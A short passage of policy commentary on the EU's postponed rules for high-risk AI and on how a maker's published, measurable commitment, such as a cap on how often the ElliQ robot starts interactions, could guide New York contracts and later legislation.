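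The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because technical standards were late. Company experts do much of the work on such standards, so they influence when a law that has to wait for the standards starts. Nobody has shown that these experts worked slowly on purpose.

A promise is more likely to help lawmakers if it includes a number and the maker publishes the results. If ElliQ's maker set a public cap on how often the robot starts an interaction and reported staying under it for a year, New York could put the same cap in its next contract, and a legislature could extend it to competitors with some idea of the cost. A maker that advertises its restraint but lobbies against such a law probably hopes its promise will be accepted instead of the law.
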